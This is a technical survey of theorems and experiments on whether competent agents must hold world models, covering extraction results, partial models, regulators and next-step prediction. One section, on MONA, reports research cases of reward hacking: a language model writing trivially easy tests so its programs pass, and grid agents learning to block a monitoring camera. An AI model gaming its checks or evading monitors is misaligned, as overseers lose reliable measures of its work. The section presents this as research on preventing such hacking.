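Even agents that plan with a learned model may not learn everything their planning method needs. MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm, learns a model from experience and plans with it. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, its training reduces an upper bound on the error in the model's value predictions. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, and is least accurate for policies that differ most from the one that collected its training data. As a result, it can't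 support effective planning from scratch. MuZero's model therefore covers only some policies, in addition to representing only some features of the world.

Other researchers design models to be partial. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from a standard learned world model, DreamerV3, and train a mask that hides as much of its internal state as possible while keeping what is needed to predict rewards. Their formal definition of relevant variables includes those that directly affect the reward and those that affect these variables one step earlier. A variable that affects the reward only through a longer chain is excluded, though it could matter to an agent that plans many steps ahead. What counts as relevant to a task can therefore depend on how far ahead one looks.

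### Learning about one transition at a time

The extraction theorem's procedure can also produce a partial model, because it estimates each transition probability separately. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals the theorem covers. For example, an investigator who wants to find out how often the storeroom door opens needs only the bets about that door.

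A robot could be optimal for those bets and incompetent at everything else. It would need no map, because the bets set no deadline and it could get back to the door between pushes by wandering at random. It would only have to get its first move right. Success at these goals, however deep they are, reveals one probability and nothing about the rest of the building. Competence at goals about a second door would add a second probability, and so on until the model was complete.

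Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a theorem for agents that are competent with only some actions in some states. They call the relevant combinations of state and action affordances. An action is afforded in a state if taking it there produces a result close enough to the intended one. For example, picking up a block is afforded when a robot arm is next to the block, but not when the arm is across the room and can't reach it.

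Their theorem keeps the earlier assumptions that the policy is deterministic and that every state is reachable, and adds that some state must afford at least two actions. It relaxes the requirement on performance. The agent can fall short of the best achievable chance of success by up to ζ (here a simple difference between the two chances), and it can exceed even this limit on any given goal with probability q, which must be below one half. An investigator can then estimate the transition probabilities for all afforded actions. With N attempts per bet, the probability that an estimate is off by φ + ε or more is at most

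ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(N(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

The agent may now answer some bets wrongly, so its answers may not have a single switching point. The proof uses the switching point that is inconsistent with the fewest answers. If N is 100, ζ is 0.2 and q is 0.01, then φ is about 0.06, and the chance of an error above 0.11 is less than one in a thousand.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the agent's mistakes on different bets are independent. An agent that believed the storeroom door opened 60% of the time, when the true figure was 30%, would make the same mistake on every bet where the difference mattered, and its answers would switch cleanly at the wrong point. The theorem allows for occasional independent errors, but not for a consistent misconception about one part of the environment, which is the kind of error one might expect from an agent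 with a patchy model.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models help with planning. A simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together on a table, and a large language model predicted the result of each action. The planning search could try any action in the full-model condition, but in the partial-model condition it considered only the actions that the language model had listed as possible in the current state. Each search could run at most four simulations, and the researchers averaged results over four runs.

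With three blocks, the search never found a rewarding state using the full model, and the robot never finished the task within ten steps. With the partial model, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average and the robot finished in five steps. When the researchers supplied a correct list of possible actions, the robot finished in two steps. With five blocks, the average reward in the test environment was 1.56 for the partial model and 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84. The standard deviation for the partial model was 0.62, so it is clearer that it outperformed the full model than that it did well in absolute terms.

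Four runs is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't test the theorem. The researchers wrote rules about which actions were possible into the prompt, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and didn't extract a model from the robot's policy. The results are evidence that ignoring irrelevant actions makes planning easier, which may be a reason for agents to develop partial models, but they don't show that competent agents have them.

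Ignoring actions can also make a task impossible. If a task requires one specific sequence of five actions, a random search over 20 actions takes 3.2 million tries on average, and a search over four takes 1,024. But if the four don't include every required action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues avoid this by giving the excluded actions a small probability, and prove that an adaptive version needs only a modest multiple of the tries that the best fixed setting would take.

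### Do successful regulators have beliefs?

If every successful agent had beliefs about its environment, the partial-model view would follow easily. Under the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, an observer can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop. A thermostat is more interesting because the beliefs attributed to it change.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat can't read the temperature. It turns the heater off when it receives a signal that the room has reached 24°C, and turns it on when it receives another signal that the room has fallen to 20°C. If the room starts at 20°C with the heater on, the thermostat will keep it between 19°C and 25°C indefinitely.

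Virgo and colleagues' construction collects all the combinations of thermostat and room states that can occur from some suitable start. While the heater is on, the room is between 20°C and 23°C, so the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the temperature is in that range. While the heater is off, the attributed range is 21°C to 24°C. These beliefs also have to update sensibly. If the heater is on and a minute passes without a signal, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room was now between 21°C and 23°C. The thermostat's belief is still 20°C to 23°C, which is less precise but consistent with that conclusion. The definition allows an agent to forget information in this way, but not to rule out a temperature that is still possible.

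Attributing beliefs to the agent does have some content. Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator if and only if suitable beliefs exist. No such beliefs exist for a thermostat with its two switches reversed, which would soon let the room get too hot or too cold. The working thermostat also tracks a real fact about the room, whether it is warming or cooling, and has to store this because it can't measure the temperature.

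But the thermostat's beliefs are about the current state of the room, while a world model in the stricter sense is about how the room responds to the heater. If the same thermostat were in a room that warms and cools by two degrees a minute, the temperature would go from 20°C to 22°C to 24°C and back, and the thermostat would work just as well. An observer who knew about the faster room would interpret the thermostat as having a model of that room, although nothing inside the thermostat had changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this. Their theorem supplies an interpretation for any environment in which the agent would succeed, including one the observer has only imagined.

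This thermostat has no world model in the stricter sense, because its behaviour fits both rooms equally well, so no one could work out from it how its room responds to the heater. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't. They suggest that systems lie on a range from the doorstop to the detective, depending on how closely their internal states are connected to their environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure a system's place on that range.

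## The view that narrow training can still produce a broad world model

A robot that only ever fetches parcels from reception might still learn how the whole building works. People who expect this rely on two separate claims. The first is that competence at a small set of simple goals can require a full world model, and there are mathematical proofs of this. The second, which is mostly conjecture, is that training may produce one general model even where a few separate rules would do.

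### How few goals force a full model

The investigator needs only the bets about a transition to recover its probability. With N attempts, the threshold k runs from 0 to N − 1, because N attempts always yield at most N successes. Richens and colleagues point out that N either-or goals are therefore enough for one transition.

The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. With ten attempts per bet, the full set contains 20,000 goals, each of depth 21.

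Competence at 20,000 goals of that depth determines every transition probability to within the theorem's error bound, and 20,000 is a tiny fraction of all such goals. A sub-goal picks out a set of state-action pairs, and 100 pairs form 2^100 sets, so a sequence of 21 sub-goals can take about 2^2100 forms. A composite goal can consist of any collection of these sequences as alternatives, so by Cifuentes's formula there are roughly 2^(2^2100) composite goals, a number with more than 10^631 digits.

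These goals are simple to describe in words but not in the theorem's terms, where a goal is a list of alternatives and each sequence of successes and failures is a separate alternative. A bet with ten attempts therefore has 2^10, or 1,024, alternatives.

### Two alternatives are enough

Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives a goal's width, and proves that goals of width 2 are sufficient. In these bets, the robot can turn left first and then get through the storeroom door on r pushes in a row. Or it can turn right first and then fail on s pushes in a row. If the door opens with probability p, the best achievable chances are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. An optimal robot turns left when

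r/s ≤ log(1 − p) / log p,

and the right-hand side rises steadily with p. The investigator first sets r and s to 1, which reveals whether p is above or below one half. If it is below, the investigator fixes s at N and raises r until the robot switches from left to right. If it is above, successes and failures swap roles.

Here is the door that opens with probability 0.3, with s fixed at ten.

| r | Chance of r successes in a row | Chance of ten failures in a row | Optimal first move |
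|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.028 | left |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.028 | left |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | right |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.028 | right |

The switch implies that log(1 − p)/log p lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so p lies between about 0.245 and 0.302. The original bets with ten attempts would put p between about 0.26 and 0.355, so the simpler goals give a slightly narrower range here. The investigator asks about N questions per transition. Because nobody knows beforehand whether p is above or below one half, the robot has to be competent at both versions of the bets, which makes 2N − 1 goals per transition, or 38,000 for the whole environment.

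The error shrinks in proportion to log N/N for optimal agents and for agents with regret below one half, though agents with regret need streaks of up to 3N. This is faster than the original theorem's 1/√N for an agent with a fixed amount of regret, but it is no improvement for an optimal agent, since the original bets already give 1/N.

The gain for imperfect agents comes from how quickly the odds change with r. A robot with regret of up to 0.4 could make the wrong choice at r = 3, where the two chances are almost equal. At r = 2 or r = 4, the wrong choice would lose about 70% of the best achievable chance. The robot can therefore go wrong only within a small range of r, which stays fixed however large N is, whereas in the original bets the corresponding range of k grows with √N.

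This makes success much less likely. The original bets always offer at least an even chance of success, whereas at r = 3 the best achievable chance here is under 3%. If s is 100, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 3 in 10^16. The theorem still applies because regret is measured relative to the best achievable chance. But a robot learning by trial and error would never see either outcome and couldn't learn which was likelier, so the goal would be useless for training even though it is simple to state.

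### A short list of tasks can be broad

Richens and colleagues suspect that many other small sets of goals would work too. Lu and colleagues use one such set, in which the robot bets on either exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. An optimal robot prefers r + 1 when p is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its choices in N bets, one for each r from 0 to N − 1, locate p to within 1/(2(N + 1)), or about 0.045 for ten attempts.

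The 20,000 goals are few compared with all possible goals, but they cover every door, lift and corridor in the building. The mathematical result is therefore about short lists of tasks, which can still be broad. It doesn't show that an agent needs a model of the whole building to do tasks confined to one part of it.

The robot could also pass all 20,000 bets without being able to do much else. It could store a list of 20,000 first moves and a fixed routine for getting back to each place it has to test. An investigator could compute the whole model from that list and use it to plan any errand. But if someone asked the robot to collect a parcel and take it upstairs, its list would have no entry for that errand.

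### One model or many rules

Large AI systems sometimes have abilities that nobody trained them for specifically, which researchers call emergent capabilities. Richens and colleagues suggest how a world model could produce them. An agent needs an implicit world model to perform well on varied training tasks, and it can then use that model for tasks it has never practised.

The first step follows from Richens and colleagues' theorem if the training tasks include a sufficient set of goals and the agent becomes competent at them. The second step is a conjecture. An accurate model contains the information needed to pursue any well-defined goal in the environment, but the robot with the list shows that an agent may be unable to use that information. Richens and colleagues say only that the model could support generalisation.

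Some theories hold that human-like cognition arose because food was unpredictable or social life was complicated. Richens and colleagues extend the idea to animals and suggest that neither condition may be needed, because simple navigation choices would require a world model if an animal had to get them right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it. This too is a hypothesis, and it depends on animals having faced choices varied and finely graded enough to serve the same purpose as the bets.

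Narrow tasks don't force an agent to learn a full world model, so the view that it may still learn one needs a different argument, usually that a reusable model is more efficient. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent can reuse a learned model on a new task by changing the goal or reward, without relearning how the environment works. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) adds that there can be many tasks and policies but only one world, though it also observes that existing work has focused on learning separate models and policies for each task. This second paper is mainly about what engineers should build, so it is weak evidence about what training produces by itself.

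By a rough calculation, a shared model of the 20-state environment takes less space than separate policies only once the agent has about 150 tasks. An optimal policy for one reward function takes about 46 bits to store, while a model that records each of the 2,000 transition probabilities as one of 11 levels takes about 6,900 bits. The exact threshold depends on how precise the model has to be and how regular the environment is, and storage is only one of the resources that learning requires. But the economy argument clearly gets weaker as the number of tasks falls, so it is weakest for narrow training.

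### Easy tasks have many solutions

A principle from neuroscience is a more direct argument against a broad model. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that an artificial network trained on a task should resemble a brain that performs the same task more closely when the task is harder, because fewer networks can do harder tasks. They call this the contravariance principle.

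Their example compares sorting photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Far more kinds of network can do the second task. By their definition, one task is harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. They acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology, since adding requirements can only remove solutions.

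A robot that is competent at all 20,000 bets is competent at the ten about the storeroom door, but not the other way round. Suppose a robot trains only on those ten. It could make either of two first moves on each of the other 19,990 bets, so there are 2^19,990 ways to answer them, all compatible with perfect performance in training. Very few of these would reveal an accurate model of the rest of the building. If training picked one at random, the robot would almost certainly lack a broad model.

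Training doesn't pick solutions at random, so the case for a broad model has to rest on which solutions training favours. One known tendency is a simplicity bias, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for solutions beyond those it favours. This bias favours a general model only when the tasks are varied enough to make that model the simpler option. For ten bets about one door, the simplest solution is probably a single estimate for that door. Training also doesn't always settle on one solution, since *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks with the same task and loss function developed several different internal structures.

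The count of 2^19,990 solutions could also mislead, because the number of solutions alone doesn't show that most of them lack a model. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that what matters is how different the solutions are from each other, and that a few very different ones can count for more than many near-copies. A million networks might store the same model of the building in different arrangements of units. Cao and Yamins partly allow for this objection, because they describe the set of solutions by its variability as well as its size.

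*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. It measures a task's difficulty by how many units in a network layer must make a real nonlinear contribution for the network to do the task. Suppose two networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, and their final layers differ only by a linear transformation and a shift. Then the individual units in their earlier layers match, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The paper leaves open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether learning avoids the exceptional cases.

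These theorems give little support to the idea that narrow training leads to a broad model. They apply only to minimal networks, and a large network trained on a few easy tasks is unlikely to be minimal. Cao and Yamins note that even a simple task can tightly constrain a small network. But a network with barely enough capacity for its task has no room for a model of everything else.

### A floor on knowledge, never a ceiling

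All the necessity results so far show that an agent with at least a given level of competence must have at least a certain amount of knowledge. Competence can't also put an upper limit on that knowledge. If a robot that is good at errands around reception were given an accurate model of the whole building but never consulted it, the robot would make the same moves as before and have the same regret on every goal, so its performance can't rule out the extra knowledge.

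The robot's performance can't show that it has the extra knowledge either, because it did just as well before anyone installed the model. So no theorem that assumes only narrow competence can show whether narrow training produces a broad model.

Nayebi observes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. To prove that two capable agents end up with equivalent memories, Nayebi has to assume that neither keeps any distinctions beyond those its decisions need. The proof therefore excludes by assumption the surplus knowledge that the broad-model view expects. Lu and colleagues similarly make no claim about an agent's knowledge of transitions on which it fails their test, since poor planning could cause the failure as easily as a poor model.

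An agent's memory and training data set real limits on its world model. A robot with 1,000 bits of memory can't hold a model that takes 6,900 bits, however it was trained. Data matters more for the broad-model view, because an agent can get broad experience while training on a narrow task. A robot learning a single errand might wander through the whole building, and so have the chance to find out how every door behaves. If it never left the ground floor, it could only guess about the doors upstairs from the ones it had tried.

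## Whether a short horizon or a lack of varied goals removes the need for a model

An agent's goals can be limited in how far ahead they reach or in how varied they are. The agents that managed without a world model in earlier examples had different limits. The robot in the theorem on myopic goals could pursue any of about a million target sets from each state of a 20-state building, but it never had to look past its next move. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, had a single errand that took many moves. So an agent can have a huge number of goals, or one that takes many moves, and still not need a model.

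The bets in the extraction theorem do force a model, because the best choice in each bet changes when p crosses a particular value. An agent that keeps choosing correctly must have information about whether p is above or below each of those values. Goals that work this way can be long or short.

### Bets at even odds

Nayebi studies agents whose goals are bets on predictions. The investigator names a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent answers yes or no to whether its observations during those actions will fall in the set, and it succeeds if it is right. Neither answer has a built-in advantage, so an optimal agent says yes when the probability of that outcome is above one half.

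Proposition 1 in Nayebi's paper shows that an optimal agent's answers to every such bet are not, in general, enough to work out the probabilities. The proof uses an environment much like this one. A lamp in the lobby will be green all day or red all day, and the chance of green is r, which is above one half. The robot has not seen the lamp yet and cannot affect its colour.

Any prediction about the lamp comes true only on green days, only on red days, on both or on neither, so its probability is r, 1 − r, 1 or 0. The best answer is yes exactly when the prediction comes true on a green day, so the robot gives the same answers whether r is 0.51 or 0.99.

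A long horizon doesn't help in this example. The lamp takes its colour once and keeps it, so a bet on a thousand observations reveals no more than a bet on the first. A door is different because each push is a new attempt, and the investigator can ask how many pushes will succeed.

### Bets against a lottery

Theorem 3 in the same paper gets the probability back by changing the bet. The robot can now bet on the outcome, or it can take a ticket in an independent lottery that wins with a known chance λ. An optimal robot bets on the outcome when p is above λ. The investigator offers K lotteries in turn, with

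λ_k = (k − ½)/K for k = 1, …, K,

and estimates p as the fraction of them in which the robot prefers the outcome. If the robot sometimes chooses at random, the investigator averages its probabilities of preferring the outcome.

Suppose the storeroom door opens with probability 0.3 and there are ten lotteries, with winning chances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal robot bets on the door against the first three and takes the lottery ticket in the other seven cases, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. The exact match is lucky, since any probability between 0.25 and 0.35 would produce the same choices, but the error can't be more than 0.05. Each bet involves only one push of the door.

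The environment with 2,000 transition probabilities would need 20,000 of these bets, as many as with ten attempts per bet. A robot that was optimal at all of them would reveal every transition probability to within 0.05, even though none of its goals extended more than one step ahead, so a short horizon doesn't remove the need for a model. Less variety in the bets does reduce that need, because with fewer lotteries the robot needs a less precise estimate of each probability, and with bets about fewer doors it needs estimates of fewer probabilities.

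This is all consistent with the theorem on myopic goals. The theorem's proof relies on the possibility that all actions have the same effect, whatever p is, and a lottery with known odds removes that possibility. The lottery works like an extra door that the investigator has rigged to open 35% of the time. If the robot prefers the rigged door, then the storeroom door opens at most 35% of the time.

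Decision theorists have long inferred probabilities from one-off choices. Richens and colleagues note that representation theorems such as Savage's typically concern the myopic case. Unlike those theorems, the lottery bets measure the agent's success against what actually happens, so low regret limits how far the estimate can be from the true p.

The letter n stands for the number of attempts in Nayebi's paper and for depth in the paper by Richens and colleagues, so a bet on a single attempt has n = 1 in the first and n = 3 in the second.

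### What a longer goal adds

Without lotteries, an investigator has to get the comparison values from attempts at the door itself, and more attempts provide more values. One attempt provides only 0.5, the probability of success p at which success and failure are equally likely. Two attempts provide two values. No successes and at least one success are equally likely when (1 − p)² = ½, so p is about 0.293. Two successes and fewer than two are equally likely when p² = ½, so p is about 0.707. Ten attempts provide ten values.

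| Goals | Pushes per goal | What an optimal robot's choices reveal when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Storeroom next", choosing between two doors | 1 | which door is better |
| Bet on one attempt (depth 3) | 1 | p is at most 0.5 |
| Bets on two attempts (depth 5) | 2 | p is between 0.293 and 0.707 |
| Bets on ten attempts (depth 21) | 10 | p is between about 0.26 and 0.355 |
| Ten lottery bets | 1 | p is between 0.25 and 0.35 |

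A single long goal requires a much less accurate model than a varied set of goals does. In the errand where the robot must choose between five doors in a row and a lift that works 70% of the time, suppose all five doors open independently with the same probability p. The robot should then choose the doors when p⁵ exceeds 0.7, which means p must exceed about 0.93. A robot that only ever does this errand needs to know whether p is above or below that threshold, but its estimate of p can otherwise be completely wrong.

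Longer goals have an advantage over lotteries when the agent is imperfect, because the same error can produce more regret. Suppose the robot behaves as if the storeroom door opened 40% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. In the ten lottery bets it goes wrong only against the 0.35 lottery, where it takes a 30% chance of success over a 35% chance. Its regret is about 0.14 on that bet and 0.014 on average. If the investigator instead asks it to bet on whether a hundred attempts will bring more than 35 successes, it will bet that they will. That bet has about a 12% chance of winning, against 88% for the alternative, so its regret is about 0.87.

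The error bound for the lottery bets shows the same weakness. If the agent's regret averages δ̄ over the bets, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With an average regret of 0.014 and ten lotteries, this allows a typical error of nearly 0.18. Unlimited lotteries would only reduce that to about 0.17. In the original theorem, the error keeps shrinking as the number of attempts grows, provided the agent's regret stays under its ceiling.

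### A regulator that acts only once

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. The repaired theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* is about a regulator that makes a single decision but doesn't know in advance which decision it will face. It first receives information, X, about the state of the system, S. It stores a summary, M, and loses access to X. Then it receives more information, Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and it chooses its action based on M and Y.

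For example, a robot starts its shift by looking down a corridor for signs of where the trolley is. Depending on what it sees, the trolley is in the storeroom with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and otherwise in the kitchen. Two different signs, wheel tracks and a rattling noise, both imply 0.6. Later the robot receives one of two orders:

- Under the first order, it must find the trolley by looking in one room. It should go to the kitchen if the probability is 0.2 and to the storeroom if it is 0.6 or 0.9.
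- Under the second order, it can either look in the storeroom or call a colleague, who can supply a trolley 75% of the time. It should look in the storeroom only if the probability is 0.9.

If only the first order were possible, the robot could store one bit, "kitchen" or "storeroom". Since either order might come, it has to distinguish all three cases. It doesn't need to remember whether it saw tracks or heard a rattle, because the best response to both is always the same. The smallest summary that allows optimal decisions therefore has one value for each probability. Wentworth's theorem generalises this by showing that the summary M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given what the regulator observed.

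The proof has two parts. If two observations lead to the same posterior, every game presents the same problem after either one, so a regulator with no spare storage keeps the same summary for both. If the posteriors differ, the best response in at least one game differs too, so the regulator must keep a different summary for each observation.

Each of the theorem's four conditions matters:

- The regulator must decide optimally. A robot that treated 0.6 as 0.9 would have a regret of only 0.2 on the second order, so a looser standard would allow it to merge the two cases.
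- The information must come in two rounds. If the robot knew its order before it looked down the corridor, it could simply store where to go.
- Storage must be as small as possible. Otherwise the robot could keep a recording of the corridor and work out the probabilities later, or not at all for orders that never came.
- The games must be rich enough, which means that for any two different posteriors at least one game must have different best responses. Two orders were enough for three probabilities, but a robot whose observations could imply any probability would need a much larger set.

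The regulator acts once, so it needs a model only because it might face a variety of games. The model usually describes the system's current state, like the beliefs an observer might attribute to a thermostat, and not its transition probabilities. But S can be any unknown fact. If S is how often the storeroom door opens, and X is a record of past pushes, the robot must keep a posterior over the door's reliability. Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions on optimality and storage exactly, so the theorem is better evidence about what makes an agent need a model than about what a particular trained system stores.

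### Predicting the next step

Some training objectives reward an agent for reporting the probability itself. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and Nayebi points out that the betting goals are related to such rules. Suppose the investigator offers lotteries whose chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the robot behaves as if the door's probability were q when it is really p. The robot chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance is between p and q, so its chance of success is on average ½(q − p)² below the best achievable. Scoring forecasts by their squared error therefore has the same effect as making the forecaster play all the lottery bets at once.

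Language models usually train on a different proper rule, log loss, which charges the model −log q when an event to which it gave probability q happens. If an event has a true probability of p, the expected charge is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. Compare this with a score that only counts how often the forecaster picks the likelier outcome, for the door that opens with probability 0.3.

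| Forecast q | Correct guesses | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.91 |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.99 |

Counting correct guesses is like offering fair bets, since every forecast below one half earns the same score. Log loss distinguishes all five forecasts. A predictor that minimised log loss for every state and action would output the environment's transition probabilities, which are a complete world model by the definition used here, even though it was trained only on next-step prediction. Near-optimal predictors must also be nearly right. By Pinsker's inequality, a predictor whose log loss is within 0.01 bits of the minimum has a typical error of at most about 0.06 in the probability it gives a yes-or-no event.

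A one-step score can also make a predictor keep track of information over long periods. Suppose it predicts each step in a log of the robot's movements, and the robot stops on the fourth floor only if it picked up a parcel an hour earlier. To predict that stop well, the predictor has to retain whether the robot picked up a parcel. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it, a predictor that assigns the right probability to every next step also assigns the right probability to every long sequence.

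How much a predictor must model to do well on this objective depends on the data. If only one step in 10,000 involves the storeroom door, a predictor that puts its probability at 0.1 instead of 0.3 loses 0.22 bits at that step but only about 0.00002 bits per step overall, so training would do little to correct the mistake. If the door never appears in the data, modeling it does not improve the predictor's score at all. Next-step prediction is therefore always short-sighted, but it is narrow only when its data lack variety.

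### Training one step at a time

Developers can also apply myopic training to an agent that acts. They reward each action only for its immediate score, but that score can depend on how useful the action is likely to be later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses this method to prevent some forms of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

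Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward. MONA trains it to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan if the overseer sees the point of it, but it gains nothing from setting up a later reward by a route that the overseer doesn't understand.

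In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which earned a score from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, regardless of how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program, which earned a score from 0 to 1 based on how many of those tests it passed. The model can cheat under this scoring. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a number is prime, it can write ten correct tests that all use non-primes, and a program that always answers "no" will pass them.

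Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method ten times, using the same scores for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were correct but too simple. The model earned a higher measured reward than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests affected only the score for the tests themselves, so the model gained nothing by making the second step, writing the program, easier. Models tried this cheating strategy during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

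Both methods also started from the same language model, with the same knowledge of Python. Nothing in MONA removes knowledge, though the experiment measured what the models did, so it can't establish exactly what they knew by the end. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopically trained agent may know how to carry out an undetectable hack, but they claim that the training gives it no incentive to do so. The agent might still pursue a hack for reasons that come from elsewhere in its training.

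A second experiment varied the horizon in the same environment. A simulated agent on a grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. Pushing in the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

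The researchers computed these policies by value iteration, which normally uses a complete description of the environment's dynamics. The difference in behaviour therefore came from the planning horizon, not from missing information about cameras and boxes. The myopic agent still did a multi-step task because its approval scores came from the value function of a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to those scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

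Training on approval moves some of the need for a model from the agent to the overseer. To earn perfect approval scores, an agent only has to know which action will score highest now, and it could know this without predicting where the boxes will end up. Myopic training can therefore reduce how much an agent must know to be competent.

How much a short horizon reduces the need for a model depends on what counts as a step. In the programming experiment, one step was a whole set of tests or a whole program. An agent that looks only one such step ahead still has to write working code, and to do that reliably it needs to know a good deal about what each line will do when the program runs.

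## Where the model extraction theorems stop applying

The extraction theorem makes several assumptions about the agent and its environment. It also assumes that the agent pursues the goals the investigator sets, since an agent pursuing another goal would give misleading answers. Later papers drop one or another of these assumptions, which usually reduces what the investigator can recover.

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | Results that do without it |
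|---|---|---|
| Regret stays under a ceiling on every goal | No bet gets an arbitrary answer | Nayebi (average regret), Lu and colleagues (one transition at a time) |
| The agent never randomises | Each bet gets one definite answer | Cifuentes, Nayebi |
| The agent sees the whole state | It knows when it is back at the door | Cifuentes, Nayebi |
| Every state is reachable from every other | The agent can repeat its attempts | Nayebi (lottery bets) |
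| Transition probabilities never change | Every attempt has the same chance of success | Nayebi (lottery bets) |

### Shallow goals and rare events

Even when all the assumptions hold, the error bound √(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−δ))) is weak for shallow goals. Suppose a door opens half the time. For an optimal agent at depth 3, which allows one push per bet, the bound is 0.5. Every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value, so the bound rules out no estimate. At depth 11, with five pushes, the bound for an optimal agent falls to 0.22. At depth 101, with fifty pushes, it is 0.075 for an agent with regret of up to 0.1.

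The bound is less informative for rare events. Suppose each push has a one in a thousand chance of setting off the fire alarm. At depth 101 and a regret of 0.1, the bound is only 0.0047, but that is nearly five times the true probability. The alarm stays silent through fifty pushes 95% of the time, so the robot bets on "at most 0" alarms and the procedure behind the bound returns an estimate of 0.

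An optimal robot would make the same bets for any alarm probability up to about 0.014, so it can treat an impossible event, a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-hundred event alike. It would take 693 pushes, at a depth of 1,387, before its bets had to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand event from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or some regret may need to learn only the more common transitions.

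### Agents that fail at some goals

The regret ceiling, δ, applies to the agent's worst goal. If the agent fails completely at even one goal, as every agent did in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite.

The researchers trained ten agents for each of eleven amounts of experience in their 20-state environment, then extracted a model from each agent using goals of various depths. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities.

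| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper bets halved the error for the most experienced agents but barely reduced it for the least experienced. This is probably because each agent chose between bets by consulting an explicit model it had estimated from its experience. Deeper bets measure those estimates more finely, but they don't correct any mistakes in them.

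The numbers fit this explanation. An agent tries each of the 100 state-action combinations about five times in 500 random steps and about a hundred times in 10,000. Twenty times as much data should reduce sampling error by a factor of about 4.5, and the error at depth 600 fell by a factor of five.

Richens and colleagues also describe a general version of this. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model to within the same bound, whether or not the model is true. An investigator who knows only that an agent acts consistently can learn what it believes about the door. To conclude that the door behaves that way, the investigator also needs to know that the agent's regret is low in the real building.

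Nayebi replaces the ceiling on regret with an average. Let δ̄ be the agent's average regret over all the bets with N attempts, counting every transition and every threshold k equally. Theorem 1 in Nayebi's paper bounds the average error of the recovered probabilities by

t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½.

γ separates clear bets from close ones. A bet has margin m if its likelier alternative has probability ½ + m. A robot that picks the wrong alternative with probability w has a regret of w · 4m/(1 + 2m). For the door that opens 30% of the time, the ten-attempt bet with k = 1 has a margin of 0.351, so a robot that gets it wrong one time in ten has a regret of about 0.08. Low average regret thus limits how often the robot can be wrong about clear bets, and only a small fraction of bets are close when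 N is large. With γ at 0.25, a thousand attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms are 0.055 and 0.03.

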